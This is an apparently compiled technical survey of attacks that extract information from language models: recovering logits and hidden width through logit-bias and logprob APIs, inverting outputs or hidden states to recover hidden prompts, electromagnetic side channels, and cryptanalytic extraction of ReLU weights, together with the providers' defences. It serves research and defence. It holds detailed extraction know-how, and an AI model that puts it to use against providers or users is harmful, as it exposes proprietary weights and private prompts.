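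The problem is the term 1 − Q, the probability left for all the other tokens. The bias has to be large enough to lift even very unlikely tokens into the top five, and those five then hold almost all the probability. In the toy model, a bias of 10 on D leaves 0.00137 for the other tokens, and a bias of 30 leaves about 3 · 10⁻¹². Near 1, 32-bit numbers are too coarse to represent such a small difference, and the formula multiplies the error by e^β. A smaller bias keeps 1 − Q measurable but may not bring the tokens into the top five, and then the attacker has to query again with a different bias. The reference-token formula doesn't use 1 − Q. With a bias of 30, it needs only the logprob of C, which is about −27 and easy to represent.

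### One logprob or none

An attacker can still recover logits from an API that returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias other than −1. Lowering a token's logit by 1 slightly reduces the sum in softmax, so the top token becomes slightly more likely. If y and y′ are the top token's logprobs before and after, the lowered token had the probability

p = (1 − e^(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

In the toy model, lowering D's logit raises the logprob of C from −0.4402 to −0.4197. From this change, the formula recovers D's original probability, 0.032. Rare tokens are much harder to measure this way. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the top logprob changes by only about 6 · 10⁻⁷, which rounding can easily hide.

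Logprobs aren't strictly necessary either. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows how to recover next-token probabilities from an interface that returns only text but accepts a logit bias. At temperature 0, which removes sampling randomness, the interface returns the token with the highest biased logit. The smallest bias that makes token i win is therefore the gap between its logit and the highest unbiased logit. The method doubles the bias until the token wins, then narrows the interval by binary search. In the toy model, D loses with a bias of 2 and wins with a bias of 4, and further queries converge on 3.

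Morris and colleagues wanted the probabilities in order to reconstruct hidden prompts, and they simulated the API with a local copy of Llama 2. Their search needed fewer queries to extract useful logits than estimating probabilities from random samples did. They had expected this because very unlikely words carry useful information but almost never appear in samples.

Searching for one token's logit at a time is slow, so Carlini and colleagues bias many tokens by different amounts in the same query. If the API returns token k, then k's biased logit is at least as high as every other token's, so each answer gives one inequality per competing token. The attacker keeps a range of possible values for each logit and narrows the ranges after each answer. At first, they chose biases from the middle of each range, but tokens with wide ranges were then returned too often, and predictable answers carry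 little information. Choosing biases that gave the tokens more equal chances of being returned made the estimates more precise and reduced the number of queries needed.

| Method | What the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token | Top five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five logits per query | Top five logprobs | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 | Top logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 |
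| Binary search, one token at a time | Top token | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, middle of each range | Top token | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, balanced chances | Top token | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The last method needs close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits of information. If a logit could lie anywhere in a range of 100, finding it to 18 binary places takes about 24.6 bits, and so at least three queries. This minimum assumes that logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Carlini and colleagues think most real logits probably cluster together, so an attack that exploited this might need fewer queries.

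### Tests on five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues tested the reference-token attack on five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024. They chose these because they were the only production models the team had advance permission to test.

| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
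| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths, but let them publish the other three because it had already retired those models. Carlini and colleagues report measured errors in the recovered output matrix only for ada and babbage. They did not try to recover the matrix for the other three models, to keep the weights secure.

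After alignment with the true weights, the two recovered matrices had RMS errors of 5 · 10⁻⁴ and 7 · 10⁻⁴. These are close to the errors for the open GPT-2 models, where the researchers had direct access to the logits, so the restricted interface raised the cost of the attack but reduced its accuracy only slightly. The logprobs from ada and babbage also showed the drop in rank that identifies LayerNorm.

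Carlini and colleagues deleted the data from the attack and shared their method with every service they knew to be vulnerable before publishing it. OpenAI then stopped the logit bias from affecting the top logprobs that its API returns. An attacker can no longer use the bias to bring an unlikely token into the list, so the reference-token method fails.

### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

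Finlayson and colleagues attacked another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0125, in February 2024. OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. To tell the different answers apart, Finlayson and colleagues left the two most likely tokens unbiased. The gap between those two logprobs stays the same whatever bias the other tokens receive, so it can be used to identify which version of the answer the API has returned. This leaves three of the five logprobs in each response for recovering other tokens. With four versions of each answer, recovering a complete output would take about 133,000 calls on average, compared with 25,000 on a consistent API.

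They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They still estimated the width as 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent width and designers traditionally choose powers of two.

The second reason is weak because a model's width need not be a power of two. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and versions of LLaMA have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measured range also contains 4,608, which is nine times 512 and a plausible width. Finlayson and colleagues don't show that about 500 of their outputs were corrupted, so their data support an upper limit of roughly 4,650 better than the exact figure of 4,096. Carlini and colleagues' confirmed figure for another version might have helped settle the question, but they haven't published it.

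### Cheaper outputs once the subspace is known

Once an attacker has collected enough full outputs to span the model's output subspace, each further output takes far fewer queries. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the attacker then needs only h entries of a new logit vector, where h is the model's hidden width, to express it as a weighted sum of the known vectors and calculate the remaining entries.

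In the toy model, suppose the attacker knows the logits for the first two prompts, (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5), and measures only the first two entries for the third prompt, 4 and 3. The only weighted sum of the known vectors that matches these entries gives each vector a weight of 1. The missing entries are therefore 3 + 4 = 7 and 0 + 5 = 5.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, this cuts the number of calls per output from 20,000 to about 800, assuming five logits per call. The attacker must first collect about 4,096 full outputs, so this doesn't make the original attack cheaper. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting them would cost between $410 and $2,724 for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on the method. One person could do this and share the result, which would stay valid only until the provider changed the output matrix.

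The shortcut would most help people who need many full outputs, for example to train a copy. It also weakens the defence of hiding logprobs, because an attacker who has to find each logit by binary search would need to do so for about 4,096 tokens instead of 100,000.

### Defences and their costs

Finlayson and colleagues expected that removing the logit bias would prevent the recovery of full outputs, because they knew of no method that worked without it. Carlini and colleagues are more cautious and suggest that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, could also leak logits. Removing the bias also takes away a tool developers use to constrain or steer a model's output. Carlini and colleagues propose replacing it with a block-list of tokens the model may not emit, which would preserve some of that control. Users could still block the top tokens to see the next ones, so an API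 that returns logprobs would have to keep the list much shorter than the model's width.

A provider could instead allow either a logit bias or logprobs in a query, but not both. Developers would keep both features, but an attacker could still recover logits by binary search. Carlini and colleagues estimate that combining the two features makes their attack ten times cheaper, so without that combination the output matrix of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct would cost about $20,000 instead of $2,000. The higher cost might deter a curious individual, but probably not a competing company that had a use for the matrix.

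Rate limits could stop the attacker from collecting enough logits for any one prompt. For a model of width 4,096, at five logits per query, a limit somewhat below 800 biased queries per prompt would hide the drop in singular values. But a limit based on the true width would reveal that width. Because one attacker can open many accounts, the provider would also have to record and pool every user's queries, which creates privacy risks. Carlini and colleagues also consider monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries, but note that attackers have often evaded earlier detectors of this kind.

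Noise makes the recovered matrix less accurate, but it also makes the logprobs less useful to honest customers. Carlini and colleagues tested noise that stays the same whenever a user repeats a prompt. For ada and babbage, they simulated this defense by adding noise to logits they had already collected, rather than testing a defended service.

Another option is to change the model itself. Adding false columns to the output matrix after training creates little overhead but hides only the model's width. A more thorough change would replace the output matrix with two layers separated by a non-linear function, with the middle layer larger than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the second layer alone would have over a billion weights, compared with 131 million in LLaMA-7B's output matrix.

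Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how much harm the attack does. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequences of losing the output layer, though they worry about later attacks that build on it. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should leave the interfaces open, because customers can use full outputs to check which model they are getting and a competitor gains little from knowing the model's width. Their argument is stronger for the width than for easy access to full outputs, which helps people copy the model's behaviour. They reply that such copying was already possible and has only become more efficient.

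### What OpenAI's interface exposes in late 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI still offers both settings that made the attack possible. Its chat API reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists a logit bias from −100 to 100 and up to 20 top logprobs for each output token. The page does not specify whether the bias changes those logprobs. If it did, one query would reveal 19 logits instead of the four available in 2024. If OpenAI has kept the restriction it introduced after the disclosure, an attacker sees logprobs for at most the 20 most likely tokens for each prompt, far too few to find the width by this method.

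The available settings also depend on the model, and OpenAI warns that newer reasoning models may not support all of them. OpenAI recommends a different interface, Responses, for new projects, and its *Create a model response* describes an option to include logprobs there too. On OpenAI's forum, one user confirms in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that requesting 20 top logprobs works with GPT-4.1 nano. Another reports in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that the same setting causes an error with the GPT-5.4 series, and that the API returns a logprob only for the token the model emitted. These are individual reports and may describe temporary faults.

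Binary search remains possible in principle on any model that accepts a logit bias, because OpenAI adds the bias before the model picks a token. At 3.7 queries per logit, finding a width of 4,096 would take about 62 million queries. OpenAI also does not guarantee that repeated requests give the same result, and a single wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half of the interval.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty because they generate hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer. Two queries with the same prompt can therefore reach the first visible token with different hidden states, and so different logits. Turning reasoning off removes this problem, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* lists that setting as the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It is unclear how well the search would work on a live service, because Carlini and colleagues used only the reference-token method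 on OpenAI's production models, and Morris and colleagues tested their search on a simulated API.

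## Recovering final hidden states from output probabilities, and prompts from hidden states

An attacker can compute a model's final hidden state from its logprobs, whether the attacker reads them from a service or reconstructs them with a logit bias. If the output matrix W is public, as it is for an open model, this takes only linear algebra. Attention carries information about the whole prompt into the hidden state, so the attacker may then be able to recover the prompt.

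### From log-ratios to the hidden state

Write g for the final hidden state and w_i for the row of W that belongs to token i. The logit of token i is w_i · g, so softmax gives

log p_i = w_i · g − log S

where S is the sum of all the exponentiated logits. As in the reconstruction of logits, the attacker removes S by subtracting the logprob of a reference token r:

log p_i − log p_r = (w_i − w_r) · g

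Each difference gives one linear equation in the h coordinates of g. With h tokens besides the reference, the attacker can stack the vectors w_i − w_r as the rows of a square matrix M and the differences as a vector y, which gives M · g = y. If the rows of M are linearly independent, then g = M⁻¹ · y. This recovers the state after the final normalisation, but not its length before normalisation.

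In the toy model of the earlier sections, the first prompt gives tokens A, B and C logprobs of −2.44, −1.44 and −0.44. Subtracting C's logprob from the other two gives −2 for A and −1 for B. The rows of W for A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the two equations are −g₂ = −2 and −g₁ = −1. Solving them gives the correct hidden state, (1, 2).

The choice of tokens matters when the logprobs contain rounding errors. Suppose the attacker can't measure B and instead uses a fifth token E, whose row (1.01, 0) is close to A's. The second equation becomes 0.01 · g₁ − g₂ = −1.99, and the solution is still (1, 2). But if the measured logprob of E is too high by 0.01, the right-hand side becomes −1.98 and g₁ becomes 2 instead of 1. The same error in B's logprob would have changed g₁ by only 0.01. In general, an error of length e in y can change g by up to e/σ, where σ is the smallest singular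 value of M. Here σ is 1 for tokens A and B, and about 0.007 for A and E.

An attacker can reduce this problem by measuring more than h tokens and solving by least squares. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) got better results from h + 100 random tokens than from the first h tokens in the vocabulary. They suspect that the rows for some of the first h tokens are nearly linearly dependent.

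If W is secret, the attacker doesn't know M, but y is still the hidden state multiplied by the same M for every prompt, as long as the attacker keeps using the same tokens. In the toy model, the three prompts give (−2, −1), (−1, −3) and (−3, −4), and the third is still the sum of the first two. Nazir and colleagues use this for compression, since h + 1 logprobs hold as much information as the full distribution when M is invertible. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means about 4,600 logprobs instead of 100,277, if the earlier upper estimate of its width is right.

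### Identifying a model by its outputs

Finlayson and colleagues use a model's output subspace to identify it. A customer who checks the subspace regularly can also narrow down what the provider has changed. If the output for a fixed prompt changes but the subspace doesn't, the output matrix is probably unchanged, and the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained other parts of the model. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest looking for low-rank changes, which would suggest the provider used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights, but they leave the algorithm for detecting these changes to future work.

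The same check could expose a company that resells an open model against its licence, because adding a hidden prompt doesn't change the subspace. However, slight fine-tuning would evade the check. A match is also weak proof of origin, since anyone who has recovered the subspace through an API can invent logprobs that lie in it.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, propose a test that is harder to fool. The final normalisation step confines a model's logits to an ellipsoid, so someone who knows W can test a logprob vector by mapping it back to a hidden state, undoing the step's learned scale and bias, and checking that the result has the right length.

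They tried this on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. Before testing, they projected each model's outputs onto the other models' subspaces, so that the older test could no longer tell the models apart. The model that had generated an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The new test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

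An outsider must fit the ellipsoid before forging such an output by any known method. Finlayson and colleagues fitted it for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. They slightly underestimated its singular values because normalisation adds a small constant to the denominator, which leaves the states just inside the sphere. At a width of 4,096, the fit would need 8.4 million outputs, or some 34 billion logprobs, and about 5 · 10²¹ operations. A processor doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need around 55 days, ignoring constant factors and memory limits. Since forgery would take a lot of computation but isn't impossible, Finlayson and colleagues claim only that outputs resist forgery, and they don't rule out a more efficient method.

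An API can reveal which model it runs without returning any probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) studies APIs that list tokens from most to least likely. Such a list gives only the sign of each log-ratio, but it still rules out most models. In the toy model, the logit of A is always halfway between those of B and D, so a ranking with A first can't have come from that model. In a random example with seven tokens and a width of three, only 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings can occur, and the proportion shrinks very quickly as the model grows.

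One test took 100 full token rankings from a checkpoint of Pythia-70M and checked whether slightly different models could have produced them. After a single training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the 100. A second test, on larger models, compared a ranking from Olmo 3 8B with what its instruction-tuned version could produce, and found a mismatch within the top 2,481 of about 100,000 tokens. An API that lists only 20 tokens returns far fewer than that.

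Finlayson and colleagues also prove that finding an output matrix to fit a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Because this is a worst-case result, they also ran a small experiment with a random 128 × 64 matrix. Fitting more than 50 rankings generally failed. Three of five attempts with 48 rankings succeeded, but the fitted matrices could not produce any of the 2,000 other rankings tested. Full rankings leak an approximate output matrix, but it is too coarse to reproduce the signature, and a provider can prevent the leak by returning a shorter list. The proof covers forged weights, and whether someone could forge a single plausible ranking is an open question.

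### Prompts from output distributions

Morris and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a hidden prompt from one next-token distribution. Nazir and colleagues replaced the distribution with the compact vector y, which made it practical to use the distributions from many generated tokens. Their inverter is based on T5, a pretrained network that takes one sequence as input and outputs another. It takes one compact vector for each token the target model generates and outputs a predicted prompt. They trained it on a collection of 2 million instructions.

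The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered word for word. The first three rows are earlier methods. Of the three test sets, only the instructions come from the same collection as the training prompts.

| What the inverter reads | Instructions | Code requests | Helpful/harmless dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, one step | 17.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
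| Full distribution, one step, tuned for this model | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Output text only | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Compact vector, one step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Compact vectors, 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

With one generation step, the compact vector does about as well as the untuned full distribution, as the algebra predicts. Most of the improvement comes from later steps. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they write, so a prompt word may become recoverable only when the model writes a related one. In one example, the inverter recovered "afraid" once the model had written "fear".

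The method has clear limits. An inverter trained on 16 steps and tested on 32 recovered 45.4 percent of the instructions exactly for Llama 2 Chat, but only 32.6 percent for Llama 3 Instruct. Hidden system messages were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlapping word sequences, the 64-step inverter scored 79.4 on instructions but only 7.7 and 10.8 on two sets of system messages. For the base version of Llama 2, which often repeats its context, the inverter recovered 48.1 percent of the code requests exactly, while the best of several hand-written queries asking for the prompt recovered 61.5 percent.

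Training is also a serious obstacle for an attacker who can reach the target only through an API. The compact vector makes each inversion cheaper, but the inverter must first be trained on examples from the target. Collecting 16 steps for each of two million prompts, at about 4,200 logprobs per step for a model of width 4,096, would take roughly 134 billion logprobs. An attacker could train on an open model instead, but inverters transfer poorly. When Nazir and colleagues moved theirs from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored 37.7 on a 100-point measure of matching tokens, compared with 61.0 for the method that uses only text.

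### Recovering a prompt token by token

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly without training an inverter. SIPIT requires much more access, because the attacker must know the model's weights and have the hidden state of every position in the prompt at one layer. An attacker could have this access when a user's device runs the first layers of a public model and sends the resulting states to a server.

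SIPIT recovers a prompt one token at a time, which works because the state at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The attacker starts with the first position and runs the model on one candidate token after another until the computed state matches the observed one. The attacker then keeps that token and repeats the search for the second position, and so on. For a ten-token prompt and Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 320,000 trials, even though there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of that length.

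SIPIT uses gradients to shorten the search. It treats the embedding of the unknown token as a continuous vector and moves it in the direction that brings the computed state closer to the observed one. It then tests the nearest real token, excludes it if it doesn't match, and continues. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT tried about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per position, or roughly 60 and 270 tokens respectively.

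Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random sequences. The algorithm recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method that looks for approximate prompts, recovered none.

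Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, use gradients to optimise the continuous vector first, for up to a fixed number of steps, and only then look for a matching token among its nearest neighbours. They too attacked GPT-2 Small, using the last-layer states of every position in ten-token prompts from web pages. They recovered 66.9 percent of the prompts exactly with limits of 1,000 steps and 2,000 neighbours, and 97.5 percent with limits of 2,000 steps and 10,000 neighbours.

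They attribute the improvement to the larger number of neighbours, but the extra steps evidently helped too. In another test, 2,000 steps with 2,000 neighbours recovered about 84 percent. Ten thousand tokens is around a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so for difficult tokens the method comes close to a plain search. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

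SIPIT recovered all of the same 100 prompts and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 and 30.6 seconds for the two settings of the slower method. An attacker using the slower method can still detect failures, because a wrong token produces a state that doesn't match, and the mismatch spreads to all later positions. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones. SIPIT provides a similar check by accepting a token only if the states agree.

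### Injectivity and imperfect states

Nikolaou and colleagues base SIPIT on a theorem that, with probability one, the map from prompts to last-token states is injective, so no two prompts share the same state. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers whose components are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. GELU and SiLU satisfy this condition, but ReLU does not. The theorem also assumes that training starts from weights drawn from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

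The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues treats the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states as a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights has probability zero of hitting. They construct one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first case. They then show that gradient steps can't map a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero, so the states still differ with probability one after training.

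This result applies to exact numbers and puts no lower limit on the distance between two states. Computers round numbers, which can make different states coincide. A state of width 4,096 stored in 16-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows more prompts than that once prompts exceed about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share a rounded last-token state. The states of ordinary texts may still be far apart. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no two states closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

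Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still finds the right token if noise shifts the observed state by less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. They also recovered all tokens from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. This shows that the algorithm works on quantised models, but it is weaker evidence that it tolerates noise. If the attacker runs the same 4-bit model, their computation reproduces the rounding errors in the observed state, so the correct token still matches.

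Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, studies noise that a defender adds to hidden states. A trained inverter that reads a whole sequence of states recovered 94 percent of the texts exactly from clean GPT-2 states, but none when Bell's preferred noise was added. This noise is larger in coordinates that have less effect on the model's predictions, so that the noise in each coordinate damages the predictions equally.

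But the defender also needs the noisy state to remain useful. Bell tested 1,536 kinds of Gaussian noise against an attacker who knows the noise distribution and tries to pick the true text from a list of candidates. None achieved both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. The preferred noise gives strong privacy, but Bell places it at one extreme of the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Bell also proves that, for a fixed amount of harm to the predictions, the signal always exceeds the noise in some direction, by an amount that grows with the width. Real prompts may not differ in that direction, so the proof doesn't by itself explain the experimental result.

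One of Bell's experiments shows how a weak test can make a defence look good. On Mistral-7B, noise concentrated in 128 directions reduced the attacker's success to 7 percent, compared with 93 to 95 percent for other noise that changed the predictions by the same amount. That attacker measured ordinary distances between states. An attacker who knew which directions were noisy and gave them less weight succeeded every time. The noise also changed the predictions by about 7 nats of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, and Bell describes predictions as destroyed at several nats.

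SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position in the prompt, though Bell wrongly describes it as needing only the last one. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. The requirement matters for attacks through an API, because someone who computes final hidden states from logprobs gets the state at the end of a hidden prompt and at each generated token, but none from earlier in the prompt. With public weights, they could check a guess at the whole prompt by running the model on it, but they couldn't check the first token separately and build from there.

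### Hidden states from electromagnetic measurements

An attacker near a device may be able to estimate a hidden state without receiving any output. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, running the public model LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct. When the processor multiplies the final hidden state by the output matrix W, its electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers being multiplied. The researchers recorded these emissions for known hidden states and trained a neural network to predict the state from the recording. Multiplying the predicted state by W, which is public, then ranks all 128,256 tokens.

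The top-ranked token was correct in 94.3 percent of new recordings of 50 words that the network had seen in training, mostly related to health and privacy. For 25 words it had not seen, the best version put the correct token among the top 100 in 67.0 percent of recordings, with a median rank of 54, but never among the top five. An attacker would therefore often learn the general subject of an unfamiliar word but not the word.

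A network trained to predict a vector close to the true hidden state can score well while learning little about the word, because hidden states for different words share a large common component. This component gave them an average cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction. The first version placed only 11.8 percent of the unfamiliar words in the top 100. Subtracting the average state before training raised this to 28.7 percent, and training the network to rank the correct token above the rest of the vocabulary accounted for most of the remaining gain.

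Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to recover the user's prompt from a single predicted state. They trained a T5 inverter on about 2.6 million pairs of prompts and states. The model is public, so they could compute the states in software. In 88.7 percent of 1,024 tests, the inverter's output contained the correct keyword. It typically paraphrased the rest of the prompt. For example, one output was an instruction to write "hello coping" once.

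This is limited evidence that a stranger could read arbitrary prompts. Every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one keyword, and the researchers measured the hidden state from which the model would generate that keyword. That state has to identify the keyword even if it doesn't preserve the rest of the prompt. The inverter also recovered the general form of the request without ever having seen the test prompts' exact wording, but all the test prompts had the same form.

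The recording conditions also favoured the attack. The researchers fixed the processor's speed and aligned the recordings with a trigger signal, which a real attacker would not have. They expect pattern matching could replace the trigger, and that training on recordings from several sessions would help when conditions change. They suggest shielding the device, randomising the order of the multiplications and masking the values during the computation as defences, but did not test any of these.

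## Recovering the weights of ReLU networks from their kinks

The attacks on a language model's last layer stop at the non-linear layers beneath it. In simpler networks, an attacker can recover the inner layers too if the activation function is ReLU. Such a network is piecewise linear. As the input moves along a line, the output changes at a constant rate until some hidden unit's input crosses zero, and then the rate jumps. Each jump, or kink, reveals part of the weights of the unit that caused it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) uses kinks to recover fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. In that paper, the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as input, and sees the exact raw output.

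### What a kink reveals

A single unit computes f(x) = a · ReLU(wx + b). The ReLU's input crosses zero at x = −b/w, where f has a kink. The slope of f is 0 on one side of the kink and a · w on the other, so it changes by a · |w| from left to right. An attacker who finds the kink and measures both slopes learns b/w and a · |w|, but cannot determine the size of w alone because of ReLU's scaling symmetry.

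The two-unit network from the first section, f(x) = 2 · ReLU(3x − 1) + 5 · ReLU(4 − x), has kinks at x = 1/3 and x = 4. Its slope is −5 before the first kink, 1 between the two, and 6 after the second. The slope changes by 2 · 3 = 6 at the first kink and by 5 · 1 = 5 at the second, which in each case is the unit's output weight times the size of its input weight.

The attacker can find a kink by extending straight lines from both sides until they cross. At x = 0 the output is 20 and the slope is −5, and at x = 1 the output is 19 and the slope is 1. The two lines cross at x = 1/3, where both equal 18.33. A query there returns 18.33, which confirms the kink. If the attacker starts from x = 0 and x = 5 instead, the lines cross at x = 2, where both equal 10, but the network returns 20. The interval must then contain more than one kink, so the attacker splits it and tries again.

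When a network has many inputs, a unit switches on or off along a flat surface, w · x + b = 0, and the gradient of the output replaces the slope. When the input crosses this surface, the gradient changes by a · w or −a · w, because the other units contribute equally on both sides. If the change is 6 in the first coordinate and −3 in the second, the second weight is −0.5 times the first. The ratios of all the coordinates give the direction of w, and the position of the kink gives b on the same scale.

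### Deeper layers and the sign problem

In a deeper network, an attacker who finds a kink doesn't know which layer caused it. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov apply the first-layer calculation to every kink they find. Kinks from the same first-layer unit give the same weight direction, while kinks from deeper layers give inconsistent directions. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can compute its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

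For the second layer, the attacker can no longer change one coordinate of the layer's input at a time. Instead, they make small random changes to the network's input, compute how these change the second layer's input, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights. About half of the first-layer units are off at any given kink, so the weights attached to them don't appear in the equations. The attacker recovers the missing weights by combining results from several kinks of the same second-layer unit.

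Errors also grow with depth. In the basic version of the attack, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third layer unrecoverable. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore use each recovered layer to predict new kinks, search nearby for the true ones, and solve for the weights again. This typically reduced the relative error from about 3 · 10⁻⁵ to 3 · 10⁻¹¹ or better.

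A harder problem is the sign. The kink at 1/3 could come from 6 · ReLU(x − 1/3), which is active on the right, or from 6 · ReLU(1/3 − x), which is active on the left. Both produce the same change of slope, but they are different functions. The example has two units and so four combinations of signs:

| Unit with kink at 1/3 | Unit with kink at 4 | Slopes from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the right | Active on the left | −5, 1, 6 |
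| Active on the left | Active on the right | −6, 0, 5 |
| Active on the right | Active on the right | 0, 6, 11 |
| Active on the left | Active on the left | −11, −5, 0 |

Only the first matches the network. A layer with d units has 2ᵈ combinations, or about a million for 20 units and 10⁷⁷ for 256.

An attacker can avoid this search if the layers narrow enough from input to output. At a unit's kink, they change that unit's input while holding the rest of the layer fixed. The output changes only when the input is pushed above zero, which reveals the sign. Attackers don't have this control in wider networks, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs.

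Their tests therefore used small networks. In the table, 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and one output.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1.5 · 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 7 · 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 · 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1.1 · 10⁻¹² |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 · 10⁻⁹ |

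### Finding signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the exhaustive search with a statistical test. From one of the target unit's kinks, the attacker moves the layer's input a small, equal distance in each direction along that unit's weight direction. These moves change the target's input more than any other unit's. ReLU passes the change on the active side and blocks it on the other, so the side where the output changes more is probably the active one. Changes in other units can cancel the signal, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 kinks and takes a majority vote.

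They tested this on a network that sorts small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. It had eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1,249,802 parameters. They found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, using separate methods for the first and last hidden layers. The test takes three queries per kink, or about 154,000 per layer, before extra checks for rounding problems. However, they assumed the attacker already had the weight ratios, so the experiment was not a complete recovery of the network.

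Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, examined which steps of the attack depend on ReLU's flat side. PReLU multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero. It still has a kink, so the change in gradient gives the weight direction. But neither side blocks the signal, which rules out the older sign test and weakens the statistical one. Chen and colleagues instead recovered the sign and the slope together by comparing the network's linear behaviour on the two sides of a kink. They also extended the attack to services that return only the top few probabilities.

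### Attacks that see only the label

If a classifier returns only its chosen label, such as "cat", an attacker can study the decision boundary, the surface where the two highest-scoring labels tie. The boundary is flat between kinks and usually bends where it crosses one. To find a bend, the attacker takes two inputs with different labels, searches between them for the point where the label changes, and follows the boundary from there.

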